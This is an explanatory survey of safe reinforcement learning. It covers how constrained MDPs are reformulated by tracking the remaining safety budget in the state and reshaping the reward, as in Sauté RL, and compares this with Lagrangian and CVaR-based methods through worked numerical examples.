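# Removing safety constraints from a Markov decision process by tracking the safety budget in the state and reshaping the reward

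## Constrained decision problems and why they resist ordinary methods

A constrained Markov decision process models step-by-step choice under uncertainty. An agent tries to collect as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the safety cost, within a budget. For instance, a delivery robot may have to reach its destination quickly while driving through as few hazards as possible. The model comes from operations research and is the starting point for much of the work on safety in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

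Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no way to enforce a separate safety limit. One remedy is to record the remaining safety budget in the agent's state and change the reward so that the agent never gains by exceeding it. This produces an unconstrained problem that standard algorithms can handle. Whether it is equivalent to the original problem depends on what "within budget" means, and researchers have used at least five definitions.

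### States, actions and the Bellman equation

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). It then moves to a next state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. When episodes have no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, which keeps the total finite and gives earlier rewards more weight.

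Write V(s) for the best expected total that any policy can achieve from state s onward. The Bellman equation ties this value to the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states. The equation turns a long planning problem into many one-step comparisons. It also means that an optimal policy can depend only on the current state (and the step number, if episodes have a fixed length). Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, place these two properties "at the heart of all RL algorithms". There is also a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

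### A second signal with a budget

A constrained MDP adds a nonnegative safety cost c(s, a) and a safety budget d to an ordinary MDP. Let C be the total safety cost of an episode, discounted if necessary. The textbook problem is to maximise expected total reward subject to the expected-cost constraint E[C] ≤ d.

In a simple example, an agent acts three times, without discounting, and each time goes fast or slow. Going fast earns a reward of 3 and has a one-half probability of incurring a cost of 1. Going slow earns a reward of 1 at no cost. The safety budget is 1.

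Going slow throughout earns 3. Each switch from slow to fast adds 2 to the reward and one half to the expected cost, so the budget allows two fast steps on average, and no policy within the budget can have an expected reward above 3 + 4 = 7. Going fast twice and slow once reaches that value. The expected-cost constraint allows this policy even though both fast steps incur a cost in one episode in four, for a total cost of 2, twice the budget.

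Even this mild constraint can mean that no single policy is best for every distribution of starting states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives an example with two states and one decision. An agent in the left state can stay, which earns no reward and does no harm, or move right, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of harm. Episodes that begin in the right state earn one unit of reward and one unit of credit against the harm, and average harm must not exceed average credit. If two thirds of episodes begin on the left, the best policy moves right from there half the time. If all of them do, it must never move, so the correct action in the left state depends on episodes that never visit it.

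The best policy may also have to randomise. In the three-step example, a budget of 0.75 would allow one fast step and a second with probability one half. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M constraints of this kind and at least one policy that satisfies them, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, such a policy needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

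### What "within budget" can mean

The average is only one statistic of C that a constraint can limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven formulations in use, some for the whole episode and some for each step. For a budget on the whole episode, five constraints matter most. The last column applies each to the plan that goes fast twice and slow once.

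| Constraint | Requirement | Fast twice, slow once (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | E[C] ≤ d | Average cost is 1, so it holds |
| Chance | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Probability is 1/4, so it holds if δ is at least 1/4 |
| Excess-loss | E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ β | Average excess is 1/4, so it holds if β is at least 1/4 |
| CVaR | Average of C over the worst fraction α of episodes ≤ d | Worst quarter averages 2; fails for every α below 1 |
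| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Probability is 3/4, so it fails |

CVaR is short for conditional value at risk. An equivalent formula, useful for optimisation, is the minimum over a threshold ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α. Notation and terminology vary between papers. Sootla and colleagues use α for the complement of the worst fraction, so their formula divides by 1 − α. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses the name CVaR for a different requirement, which the table lists as the excess-loss constraint.

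The almost-sure constraint implies all the others, at any setting of δ, β or α. The CVaR constraint is the next strictest. It implies the expected-cost constraint because the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. It also implies the chance constraint with δ equal to α. If more than a fraction α of episodes exceeded the budget d, every episode in the worst fraction α would exceed it, and so would their average.

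The converse does not hold, because a chance constraint limits how often the agent overspends but not by how much, so an overspend of 1,000 counts the same as an overspend of 1. The excess-loss constraint accounts for both frequency and size. At β = 0 it is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint. At any larger β, it allows an average cost as high as d + β, so it does not quite imply the expected-cost constraint for the original budget.

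A strict enough limit on the average cost also limits the probability of a high cost. If the cost C is never negative, the probability that it exceeds d is at most E[C]/d, so keeping the average below δ·d guarantees a chance constraint at level δ. Wachi and colleagues give a similar bound for unsafe states: the probability of ever entering one is at most the expected number of visits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitably chosen constraint on an expected sum can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. Limiting the average can rule out better plans that satisfy the chance constraint. In the three-step example, guaranteeing δ = 1/4 this way requires an average cost of at most 1/4, which limits the value to 4, even though the plan worth 7 meets the same chance constraint.

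### Pricing the cost: the Lagrangian method

The usual way to handle an expected-cost constraint is to charge for the cost. The Lagrangian method picks a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

E[total reward] − λ · (E[C] − d)

For a fixed λ, and with the same discount factor for reward and cost, this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so any standard algorithm can work on it. After each round of training, the method adds a small multiple of (average cost − d) to λ, never letting λ fall below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation" that rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely under.

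In the three-step example, a fast step is worth 3 − λ/2 after the penalty and a slow step is worth 1. These are equal at λ = 4, where every policy scores 3, and adding back λ·d = 4 gives 7, the correct constrained optimum. The match reflects a more general result. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian approach for a broad class of such problems and found no gap between the linear program that yields the constrained optimum and its dual, in which the multipliers appear.

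Even the right value of λ does not determine the right policy. At λ = 4, going fast three times and never going fast both tie with the correct plan. In general, as the 2020 blog post notes, fixing λ leaves an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the constrained problem may not have one.

The same tie makes training unsteady. When the Lagrange multiplier is below 4, the best response is to go fast three times, at an average cost of 1.5, so the multiplier rises. When it is above 4, the best response is to go slow three times, at zero cost, so the multiplier falls. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the oscillation and overshoot of real training runs to the update rule, which reacts only to the sum of past violations. They added terms for the current violation and its rate of change,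 as in an industrial controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further, using a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the earlier update rules as special cases. The problem evidently remains open, since *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) still gives this oscillation as a reason to change the form of the penalty.

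The relative update speeds of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier also matter. In the blog post's simulation with one state and two actions, only the quantity updated more slowly settled down. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two update speeds update the multiplier more slowly, which leaves the policy swinging between extremes.

Better controllers can reduce these problems, but the method's other limit would remain even with perfect training, because the Lagrange multiplier responds only to the average cost. Suppose the agent in the three-step example chooses at random before each episode, going fast at every step with probability two thirds and slow at every step otherwise. Its average reward is again 7 and its average cost again 1, but it now overspends in one episode in three. The Lagrangian method scores this plan the same as the one that overspends in one episode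 in four. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to expected-cost constraints because an optimal policy may offset rare catastrophes with frequent excess caution.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a starker example with a budget of 25. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averages four times the budget. They also tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In every combination they report, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their results are as much evidence of failed training as of a badly chosen constraint. Constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that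 enforces the same average constraint without a multiplier, gives clearer evidence that the constraint is at fault. Its average cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide cleaner evidence from a simulated driving task, again with a budget of 25. Three agents trained under an expected-cost constraint all met it, with average costs between 19 and 24. But they exceeded the budget in 29 to 36 per cent of episodes, with an average cost of around 50 in those episodes. Two of the agents received a running total of past cost as an input. They exceeded the budget slightly more often than the third, presumably because a constraint on the average gave them little incentive to use the total.

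### What the current state leaves out

For constraints other than the expected-cost one, a policy based only on the current state lacks information it needs. Sootla and colleagues extend this objection to constrained MDPs in general. They see no clear counterpart of the Bellman equation for the constrained problem, and they think it odd that actions should not depend on the constraint at all. The objection goes too far for the expected-cost constraint, at least when reward and cost share a discount factor. Any policy then has a memoryless counterpart that takes each action in each state with the same discounted frequency as the original. Expected reward and expected cost depend only on those frequencies, so the memoryless policy does just as well.

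Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove that the probability of overspending, unlike an expected cost, cannot be split into contributions from separate stages. The last step of the three-step example shows why. Going fast there adds one half to the expected cost regardless of earlier steps, but it raises the probability of overspending by one half only if the agent has incurred a cost of exactly 1 so far. If the agent has incurred no cost or has already overspent, going fast does not change that probability. Kim and Jang therefore score a finite list of complete strategies instead of planning stage by stage.

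The change in difficulty is also a formal result. McMahan (2025) explains in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that linear programming finds the best randomised policy under expected-cost constraints in polynomial time. Under chance or almost-sure constraints, the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. If the policy must be deterministic, even a single expected-cost constraint makes the problem NP-hard.

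Under the almost-sure constraint, a policy in the three-step example that depends on the step number but not on the cost so far can go fast at only one step, earning 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If it went fast with positive probability at two steps, both could incur a cost, and the total of 2 would exceed the budget. The policy must rule out a second fast step even in episodes where the first incurred no cost, because it can't distinguish them from episodes where it did. A policy that also tracks the remaining budget can go fast again in those episodes, so it can do better without ever exceeding the budget.

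## Recording the past in the state: control theory and risk-sensitive planning up to 2021

The idea of adding a running total of past costs to the state is older than safe reinforcement learning, and researchers in several fields arrived at it for different purposes. In 1977, the economist David Kreps gave an early general treatment for agents whose utility depends on the whole history of an episode. If a summary of the history contains everything that matters for future utility, the agent can include it in the state and plan in the usual way. Later methods differed in what they used as the summary, how they treated the reward and whether they still had a constraint to satisfy.

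### A limit on total effort

The earlier work closest to a safety budget comes from control theory. Sootla and colleagues trace their method to *Nonlinear Control Synthesis under Double Constraints* (Daryin and Kurzhanski, 2005), in which a controller steers a system that an unknown disturbance also affects. The control u(t) must stay within hard bounds at every moment, and its total effort, the integral of ‖u(t)‖² from start time t₀ to end time t₁, must not exceed a budget d.

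To avoid handling two types of constraint, Daryin and Kurzhanski add a state z that starts at d and falls as the controller uses effort:

dz/dt = −‖u(t)‖², with z(t₀) = d

The limit on the integral is now the end-point condition z(t₁) ≥ 0. Effort is never negative, so z never increases, and checking it at the end is equivalent to checking it throughout. The objective does not change, and an explicit constraint remains, but only on the final state. The system's equations and the bounds on the disturbance are known, but the disturbance has no specified probabilities, so the distinction between overspending on average and overspending with some probability does not arise.

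### Minimising the average of the worst outcomes

In risk-sensitive planning, a running total first proved useful for a problem with no constraint. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott (2011) looked for the policy that minimises the CVaR (another name for Average-Value-at-Risk) of the total discounted cost C, with no separate reward.

A small example shows why such a policy needs memory. An agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 0 or 3 with equal probability. The aim is to minimise the average total cost of the worst half of episodes. If the agent cannot remember the first cost, this average is 4, whether it takes the certain cost, the gamble or any random mixture of the two. An agent that remembers can take the certain cost after a 0 and the gamble after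 a 2. Its total is 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, so the worst half averages 3.5.

Here only the part of the total above 2 matters. After a first cost of 2, every further unit counts, so the agent should choose the gamble, which has the lower average cost. After a first cost of 0, the agent should choose the certain cost, which brings the total to exactly 2, because the gamble might push it above 2.

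Bäuerle and Ott turn this reasoning into a general method. They start from the formula that makes CVaR the minimum of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α over a threshold ν. Since the policy is also the result of a minimisation, the two can be done in either order. For a fixed ν, the remaining task is to find the policy with the smallest expected excess over ν. Write y for the current threshold, c for the cost of the next step and C′ for the discounted cost of everything after it. Then

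max(c + γC′ − y, 0) = γ · max(C′ − (y − c)/γ, 0)

After incurring the cost c, the agent therefore faces the same kind of problem with a new threshold:

y′ = (y − c)/γ, starting from y = ν

Subtracting c records the cost. Dividing by γ expresses what is left in the units of the next step, because later costs count for less. If W(n, s, y) is the smallest expected excess with n steps left, it satisfies a Bellman equation on the augmented state (s, y):

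W(n, s, y) = min over a of γ · E[ W(n − 1, s′, (y − c)/γ) ], with W(0, s, y) = max(−y, 0)

The original costs now only change y, and the agent incurs a single penalty at the end for any excess. Bäuerle and Ott prove that some optimal policy depends only on s, y and the number of steps left. They assume that costs are nonnegative and bounded, that the available actions form a compact set and that the model satisfies some continuity requirements.

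A second minimisation, over the single variable ν, gives the starting threshold. The function to minimise is ν + W(N, s₀, ν)/α, where N is the length of the episode and s₀ is the first state. A minimum exists because this function is continuous and grows without limit as ν increases or decreases. Finding it requires little extra planning, since the recursion already covers different values of y. In the example, starting thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 give 4.5, 3.5 and 4, so the agent should start from 2. In general, the best ν is the value at risk, the lowest level that the total cost stays within with probability at least 1 − α.

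Without y, step-by-step planning can go wrong even when memory would not improve the result. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, an agent can either wait at no cost, with a one-half chance of falling into a state that costs 1 per step, or leave for good at a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.4, and the aim is again to minimise the average cost over the worst half of episodes. With two decisions to make, waiting twice and waiting once before leaving are equally good, because the worst half consists of the episodes in which the agent fell into the costly state after the first wait, and the second decision doesn't affect those. If the agent faced only the second decision, however, waiting would cost 0 and leaving 0.5. An optimal plan can therefore contain a second step that would be a mistake on its own, which the ordinary Bellman equation rules out.

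Bäuerle and Ott point out that this inconsistency disappears if the agent fixes ν instead of α as its measure of risk aversion. The plan for the remaining steps is then always optimal for the updated threshold. They also extend the method to episodes without a fixed end.

The threshold y follows the same update rule as a discounted safety budget, and both are examples of what later work calls stock. But ν is a by-product of the optimisation, whereas a safety budget is a limit someone sets in advance.

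### Chance constraints and CVaR constraints

Minimising CVaR does not solve chance-constrained problems. Bäuerle and Ott compare a certain cost of 0.5 with a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. The certain cost has the lower average over the worst half of outcomes, 0.5 against 2. But only the gamble meets a requirement to incur no cost at least half the time.

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, studied such probabilities directly. In their main problem, the agent maximises the probability of reaching a target level of performance. In a variant, that probability is a constraint. They prove that both problems are NP-hard but that a pseudo-polynomial algorithm solves them. Its running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers involved, but not in the number of digits needed to write them.

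Tracking the remaining budget in the state can turn a chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint. If costs and the budget d are whole numbers and episodes have a fixed length, the remaining budget z takes the values d, d − 1 and so on down to 0, plus one value for "overspent". The augmented MDP therefore has d + 2 copies of each original state. If each episode that ends overspent incurs a separate cost of 1, the expected value of that cost is the probability of overspending, and linear programming can handle the resulting constraint on the larger MDP. The problem can still be NP-hard because a budget of a million takes only seven digits to write but creates about a million copies of each state. The task reward is unchanged, and an explicit constraint remains.

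More recent work on chance constraints follows the same pattern. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds two binary coordinates to the state. One is 1 while the path so far has been safe, and the other is 1 only at the first unsafe state. An episode has at most one first unsafe state, so the expected sum of the second coordinate is the probability of ever being unsafe. This gives an additive constraint, and the method then applies a Lagrange multiplier to it.

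Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, brought Bäuerle and Ott's running total into reinforcement learning with constraints. Their agent has a separate task objective and must keep the CVaR of its safety cost within a budget d. With reward maximised, the Lagrangian form of their problem is to choose a policy and a threshold ν to maximise, and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to minimise,

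E[total reward] − λ · ( ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α − d )

For fixed λ and ν, this is an ordinary MDP on the augmented state (s, y). The extra coordinate starts at ν and follows the update y′ = (y − c)/γ. The agent collects the task reward as usual until the episode ends, when it receives

−(λ/α) · max(−y, 0)

This penalty is proportional to the excess over ν, and it adds up to the expected-excess term in the Lagrangian when reward and cost have the same discount factor.

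Training has to find the policy, ν and λ together. The method moves ν until the probability of exceeding it matches α, and raises λ whenever the estimated CVaR is above d. The threshold ν changes fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier λ, so the slower quantities are nearly constant while a faster one adjusts. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum, under assumptions that include a bound on episode length and the existence of a policy whose CVaR is strictly below d.

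They treat chance constraints in nearly the same way. The extra coordinate starts at the budget itself, so there is no ν to find, and the final penalty is a flat λ for using up the budget, however large the excess. (Their constraint counts spending exactly d as a violation.)

Both cases need the multiplier because the constraint permits some overspending, and λ sets the penalty at which the agent chooses the permitted amount. If the final penalty were infinite, the agent would avoid any chance of exceeding the threshold, which is stricter than either constraint requires.

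Chow and colleagues rely on the earlier results to claim that a deterministic policy using the state, the time and the accumulated cost is optimal. Sootla and colleagues note that those results concern CVaR as an objective and, as they read them, do not cover CVaR as a constraint, so they think the form of the optimal policy and the Bellman equation for the constrained problem may still be open questions.

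The doubt seems more serious about whether the policy can be deterministic than about what it needs to remember. Once ν is fixed, the CVaR constraint is an expected-cost constraint on the augmented MDP, with terminal cost max(−y, 0). The usual theory then gives an optimal policy that depends on the augmented state and the time but may have to randomise.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add the Lagrange multiplier to the state. They study tasks that never end, in which the long-run average of each of several rewards must reach a required level. This is equivalent to an expected-cost constraint, because a lower limit on a reward is an upper limit on a cost of the opposite sign.

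Their motivating example has three locations. From the base, an agent must go to site 1 or site 2. From either site, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It achieves this by choosing each available action with probability one half, which splits its time equally among the three locations.

Suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour by giving a reward of 1 at the base, λ₁ at site 1 and λ₂ at site 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward does not favour the right one. No fixed weighting therefore singles out a policy that does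 the task. The tie at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 is the same kind as the one at λ = 4 in the three-step example, but here even the policies on either side of the tie are useless.

The solution is to keep changing the weights while the agent acts. During training, the agent learns a policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as input and is optimal for the weighted reward at any given values of the multipliers. Nothing updates the multipliers at this stage except random sampling. Once the trained policy is running, the method updates each multiplier after every block of steps:

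λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ − η · (average of rᵢ over the block − required level) )

Here rᵢ is the reward for requirement i and η is a step size. When the agent falls short of a requirement, its multiplier λᵢ rises until the policy switches to behaviour that makes up the shortfall. As long as λᵢ starts at zero and never hits the lower limit, it is a multiple of the accumulated shortfall. The multiplier is therefore another running total, but it also sets the reward.

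Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far any single reward can be from its required level. They assume that some policy exceeds every requirement and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run average. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy converges to an optimal one, and in the three-location example it never does. At site 1 the agent alternates between periods of always leaving and always staying, and the time average is exactly one third.

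An ordinary method that adjusts the policy and the multipliers together switched in a similar way but reacted much more slowly. After the multiplier crossed the critical value, it needed about 8,000 more ten-step rollouts to change its behaviour, because it had to relearn the policy each time. In a larger test, with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of the augmented method met the requirements.

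Sootla and colleagues object that tracking the accumulated cost directly would give a similar guarantee without the Lagrangian method. The guarantees differ because a long-run average can recover from any finite period of violation. A constraint on that average can therefore hold with probability one even if the agent greatly exceeds the cost limit for a while, which an almost-sure constraint on an episode's budget would not allow.

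Constraints on long-run averages can now also be handled without a multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks cumulative constraint information in the state and reshapes the reward with the change in a penalty function of that total. The function grows quadratically at first and then linearly, which keeps the change from any single step bounded.

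### Budgets that the policy allocates

Some methods include a budget in the state without recording past spending. Boutilier and Lu introduced budgeted MDPs in 2016, in work on dividing a budget among many parallel processes. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) extended the model to continuous states and unknown dynamics in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*. Because the usual constrained MDP requires a designer to fix the budget before training, they wanted one policy that takes the budget as an input and works for a range of budgets.

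The augmented state in this model is (s, b), where b is the allowance for expected future cost. The policy chooses an action and the allowance for the next step. The update to b does not use the action's actual cost.

In the three-step example with a budget of 1, a fast step has an expected cost of one half, so afterwards the policy can set an allowance of one half whether or not the step incurred a cost. That is enough for a second fast step, even in an episode that has already used its whole budget. A safety state would instead be 0 after a cost of 1 and 1 after no cost. An allowance therefore suits the expected-cost constraint, but it does not show whether the current episode has exceeded its budget.

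Carrara and colleagues keep the constraint and treat the task reward and the cost as separate signals. They derive a Bellman equation for the pair of values, in which each step requires finding the mixture of actions and next allowances that has the highest expected reward and an expected cost of at most b. If each option is a point with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, the best mixture lies on the upper edge of the region that the points span. When neighbouring points on that edge have costs q₁ ≤ b < q₂, the policy picks the second with probability (b − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁). This exact calculation replaces the multiplier and produces the randomisation that expected-cost constraints can require.

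This method has a weaker guarantee of convergence. Each application of an ordinary discounted Bellman equation shrinks the error in the estimated values to at most γ times its previous size. Carrara and colleagues prove that their version can instead enlarge the difference between two estimates by an arbitrarily large factor. The procedure did converge in their experiments, and they conjecture that it shrinks errors when the value functions are smooth enough.

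### Ending the episode on overspending

By 2021, some methods had removed both the constraint and the multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) keeps a damage budget in the state and subtracts each step's damage from it. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) ends the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. The state includes the accumulated cost, which is equivalent to the remaining budget z. The agent receives the task reward while z ≥ 0, but once z < 0 it moves to a final state it cannot leave and receives a fixed termination reward. Sun and colleagues state that, if this termination reward is low enough, the optimal policy is the same as in the original constrained problem.

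Sun and colleagues begin with a constraint on expected cost, in a setting with deterministic transitions, but then define the permitted policies as those whose total cost actually stays within the budget. The two constraints can differ even with deterministic transitions, because the policy may randomise. With a budget of 1, tossing a coin between a plan with cost 0 and a plan with cost 2 meets the expected-cost constraint, but a low enough termination reward makes the coin toss a bad choice. The construction therefore enforces the limit on every episode. The formal statement also considers only policies that ignore the accumulated cost, although Sun and colleagues later write that tasks with a budget need both the remaining budget and the remaining time in the state.

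Early termination can reduce the reward lost during learning. Sun and colleagues show this for the special case in which unsafe states form a region the agent cannot leave. With S states, U of them unsafe, some learner with termination loses less reward in the worst case than any learner without it, by a factor of at least S/(S − U + 1). If 51 of 100 states are unsafe, the factor is 2.

The drawback is that the agent's early attempts end quickly, so it sees fewer states and standard algorithms learn poorly. Sun and colleagues address this with a meta-learning technique that helps the policy generalise to states it has rarely visited. In their experiments, they also simplified the constraint by treating any costly region as forbidden, even in tasks that allowed some cost. This sets the budget to zero, so there is no remaining budget to track.

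## The 2022 construction: remaining budget as state, overspending as penalty

Daryin and Kurzhanski had reduced a limit on total effort to a condition on the final state. Sootla and colleagues removed that last condition too, by changing the reward, and carried the idea over to systems with random and unknown dynamics. They call the result a Sauté MDP, short for "safety augmented". It has no multiplier, and an episode continues after the agent overspends, with a penalty at every remaining step. (Their paper minimises a task cost, which is the same as maximising a reward of the opposite sign.)

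### From a constraint to an ordinary MDP

Let c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on be the safety costs at successive steps, and let γₛ be the safety discount, which may differ from the discount γ on rewards. The constraint on an episode is

c₀ + γₛ·c₁ + γₛ²·c₂ + … ≤ d

As in Daryin and Kurzhanski's problem, costs are never negative, so the whole sum is within the budget exactly when the running total is within it at every step. The agent receives its reward step by step, so a constraint must be checkable at each step to become part of the reward. Sootla and colleagues therefore replace one constraint with infinitely many, though they admit that this "seems counterintuitive".

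The equivalence no longer holds if the agent can earn costs back. With a budget of 1, an agent that incurs a cost of 2 and then recovers 1 finishes within the budget but exceeds it along the way. This construction would enforce the limit at every step, which is then stricter than a limit on the total. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* calls limits at every step anytime constraints and credits McMahan and Zhu (2024) with planning and learning algorithms for them, which also add the accumulated cost to the state.

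The next step is to track what remains. Let wₜ be d minus all discounted costs before step t. A cost of cₜ lowers it by γₛᵗ·cₜ, so updating w requires knowing the step number. Sootla and colleagues avoid this by tracking zₜ = wₜ/γₛᵗ instead:

zₜ₊₁ = (wₜ − γₛᵗ·cₜ)/γₛᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γₛ

Without the step numbers, the rule is

z′ = (z − c)/γₛ, starting from z = d

Bäuerle and Ott's threshold follows this rule. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns from recorded data, still divides the remaining budget by the discount.

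Since γₛᵗ is positive, z and w always have the same sign, and z ≥ 0 means the agent has not overspent so far. The value of z is the largest cost the agent can incur at the current step without overspending. With a budget of 10, a safety discount of 0.9 and a cost of 4 at the first step, the safety state becomes 6/0.9, or about 6.7. If the second step has zero cost, the state rises to about 7.4. The agent can then incur a cost of 7 at the third step, because it counts for only 0.81 × 7 = 5.67 of the 6 units left in the original budget.

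The next value of z depends only on the current z and the current cost, so the pair (s, z) is a proper state for an MDP. Only the reward still needs changing:

r̃(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −∞ if z < 0

A policy with any positive probability of overspending now has an expected total reward of −∞. Any policy with a finite value must therefore satisfy the constraint almost surely, and its reshaped reward equals the task reward. Learning algorithms cannot work with infinite rewards, so in practice a finite penalty −n replaces −∞. This makes the reshaped problem an approximation whose quality depends on n.

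For finite n the Bellman equation has its usual form, with z as one more coordinate:

V(s, z) = max over a of [ r̃(s, z, a) + γ · E V(s′, z′) ]

The infinite penalty has a counterpart in the Lagrangian method. Sootla and colleagues point out that, for a fixed policy, the worst-case multiplier is zero if the average cost is within the budget and infinite otherwise. The reshaped reward applies this zero-or-infinite penalty to each episode separately, so low-cost episodes can no longer offset high-cost ones. The penalty is also the same however far z falls below zero, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that an agent may therefore learn little from its violations.

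The safety discount appears only in the update of z, and the reward discount only in the Bellman equation. The two discounts can therefore differ without complicating the theory, unlike in the Lagrangian method.

### The three-step example

In the earlier example, an agent acts three times with a budget of 1 and no discounting. Going fast earns 3 but has a 1/2 chance of incurring a cost of 1, while going slow earns 1 at no cost.

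The formula for r̃ checks the value of z at the start of a step, so the penalty for overspending arrives one step late. In a task without end, a violation still eventually incurs the penalty. In an episode with a fixed end, overspending at the last step incurs no penalty because no step follows it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the same check on the old z in its reshaped reward for episodes of fixed length. Taken literally, this formula would let the agent go fast at the last step of every episode. The best policy in the example would then earn 8, more than even the expected-cost constraint allows, and would overspend in three episodes out of eight. Checking the new value z′ after each step fixes this, and working code does so.

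With that check and an infinite penalty, backward induction solves the problem by working from the last step to the first, using the values it has already found. When the remaining budget is 0, going fast risks the infinite penalty, so the agent must go slow. When the remaining budget is 1, a fast step leads to a budget of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

| Steps left | Best value with budget 0 left | Best value with budget 1 left |
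|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow: 1 | Fast: 3 |
| 2 | Slow: 1 + 1 = 2 | Fast: 3 + ½·3 + ½·1 = 5 |
| 3 | Slow: 1 + 2 = 3 | Fast: 3 + ½·5 + ½·2 = 6.5 |

With a budget of 1 left, going slow would be worth 1, 4 and 6 in the three rows, so going fast is better in every row. The optimal policy is to go fast until the first cost and slow afterwards. It earns 5 in half the episodes, 7 in a quarter and 9 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 6.5. It never spends more than 1.

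A policy that meets the almost-sure constraint without tracking the budget earns 5. The new policy earns the same in its worst case, when the first fast step incurs a cost, so tracking the budget can raise the total but never lowers it.

The expected-cost optimum is 7, half a point higher, because the almost-sure constraint does not let one episode use budget left over from another. In one episode in eight, the agent goes fast three times without incurring any cost and finishes with its budget unspent, so its average cost is 7/8. An expected-cost constraint would let other episodes use the spare 1/8, which is worth 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 at the Lagrange multiplier of 4 found earlier. However, the solution under the almost-sure constraint is deterministic and avoids the ties that made the Lagrangian method oscillate.

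Sootla and colleagues illustrate the need for z with a picture. Two routes to a goal cross inside a hazardous area, where a robot incurs a cost for every moment it stays. Either route keeps the robot within its budget, but switching routes at the crossing breaks the constraint. A robot that observes only its position cannot tell which way to continue. The example assumes that the robot may reach the crossing by either route, perhaps because it starts from different places. If it always arrived by the same route, its position would be enough.

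### A wrapper around the environment

The construction can be implemented without changing the learning algorithm. Most reinforcement learning code interacts with a task through two functions, a convention that the toolkit OpenAI Gym made standard. `reset` begins a new episode and returns the first observation, and `step` takes an action and returns the next observation and the reward. Sootla and colleagues put the task inside a wrapper, a layer of code that offers the same two functions and adjusts what passes through them.

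The wrapper's reset function restarts the original task, sets z to its starting value and appends it to the observation. The step function does the following:

1. It passes the agent's action to the original task and collects the next observation, the reward and the safety cost.
2. It subtracts the cost from z and divides the result by γₛ.
3. It keeps the reward if the constraint still holds and otherwise replaces it with the penalty.
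4. It appends the new z to the observation and hands both observation and reward to the agent.

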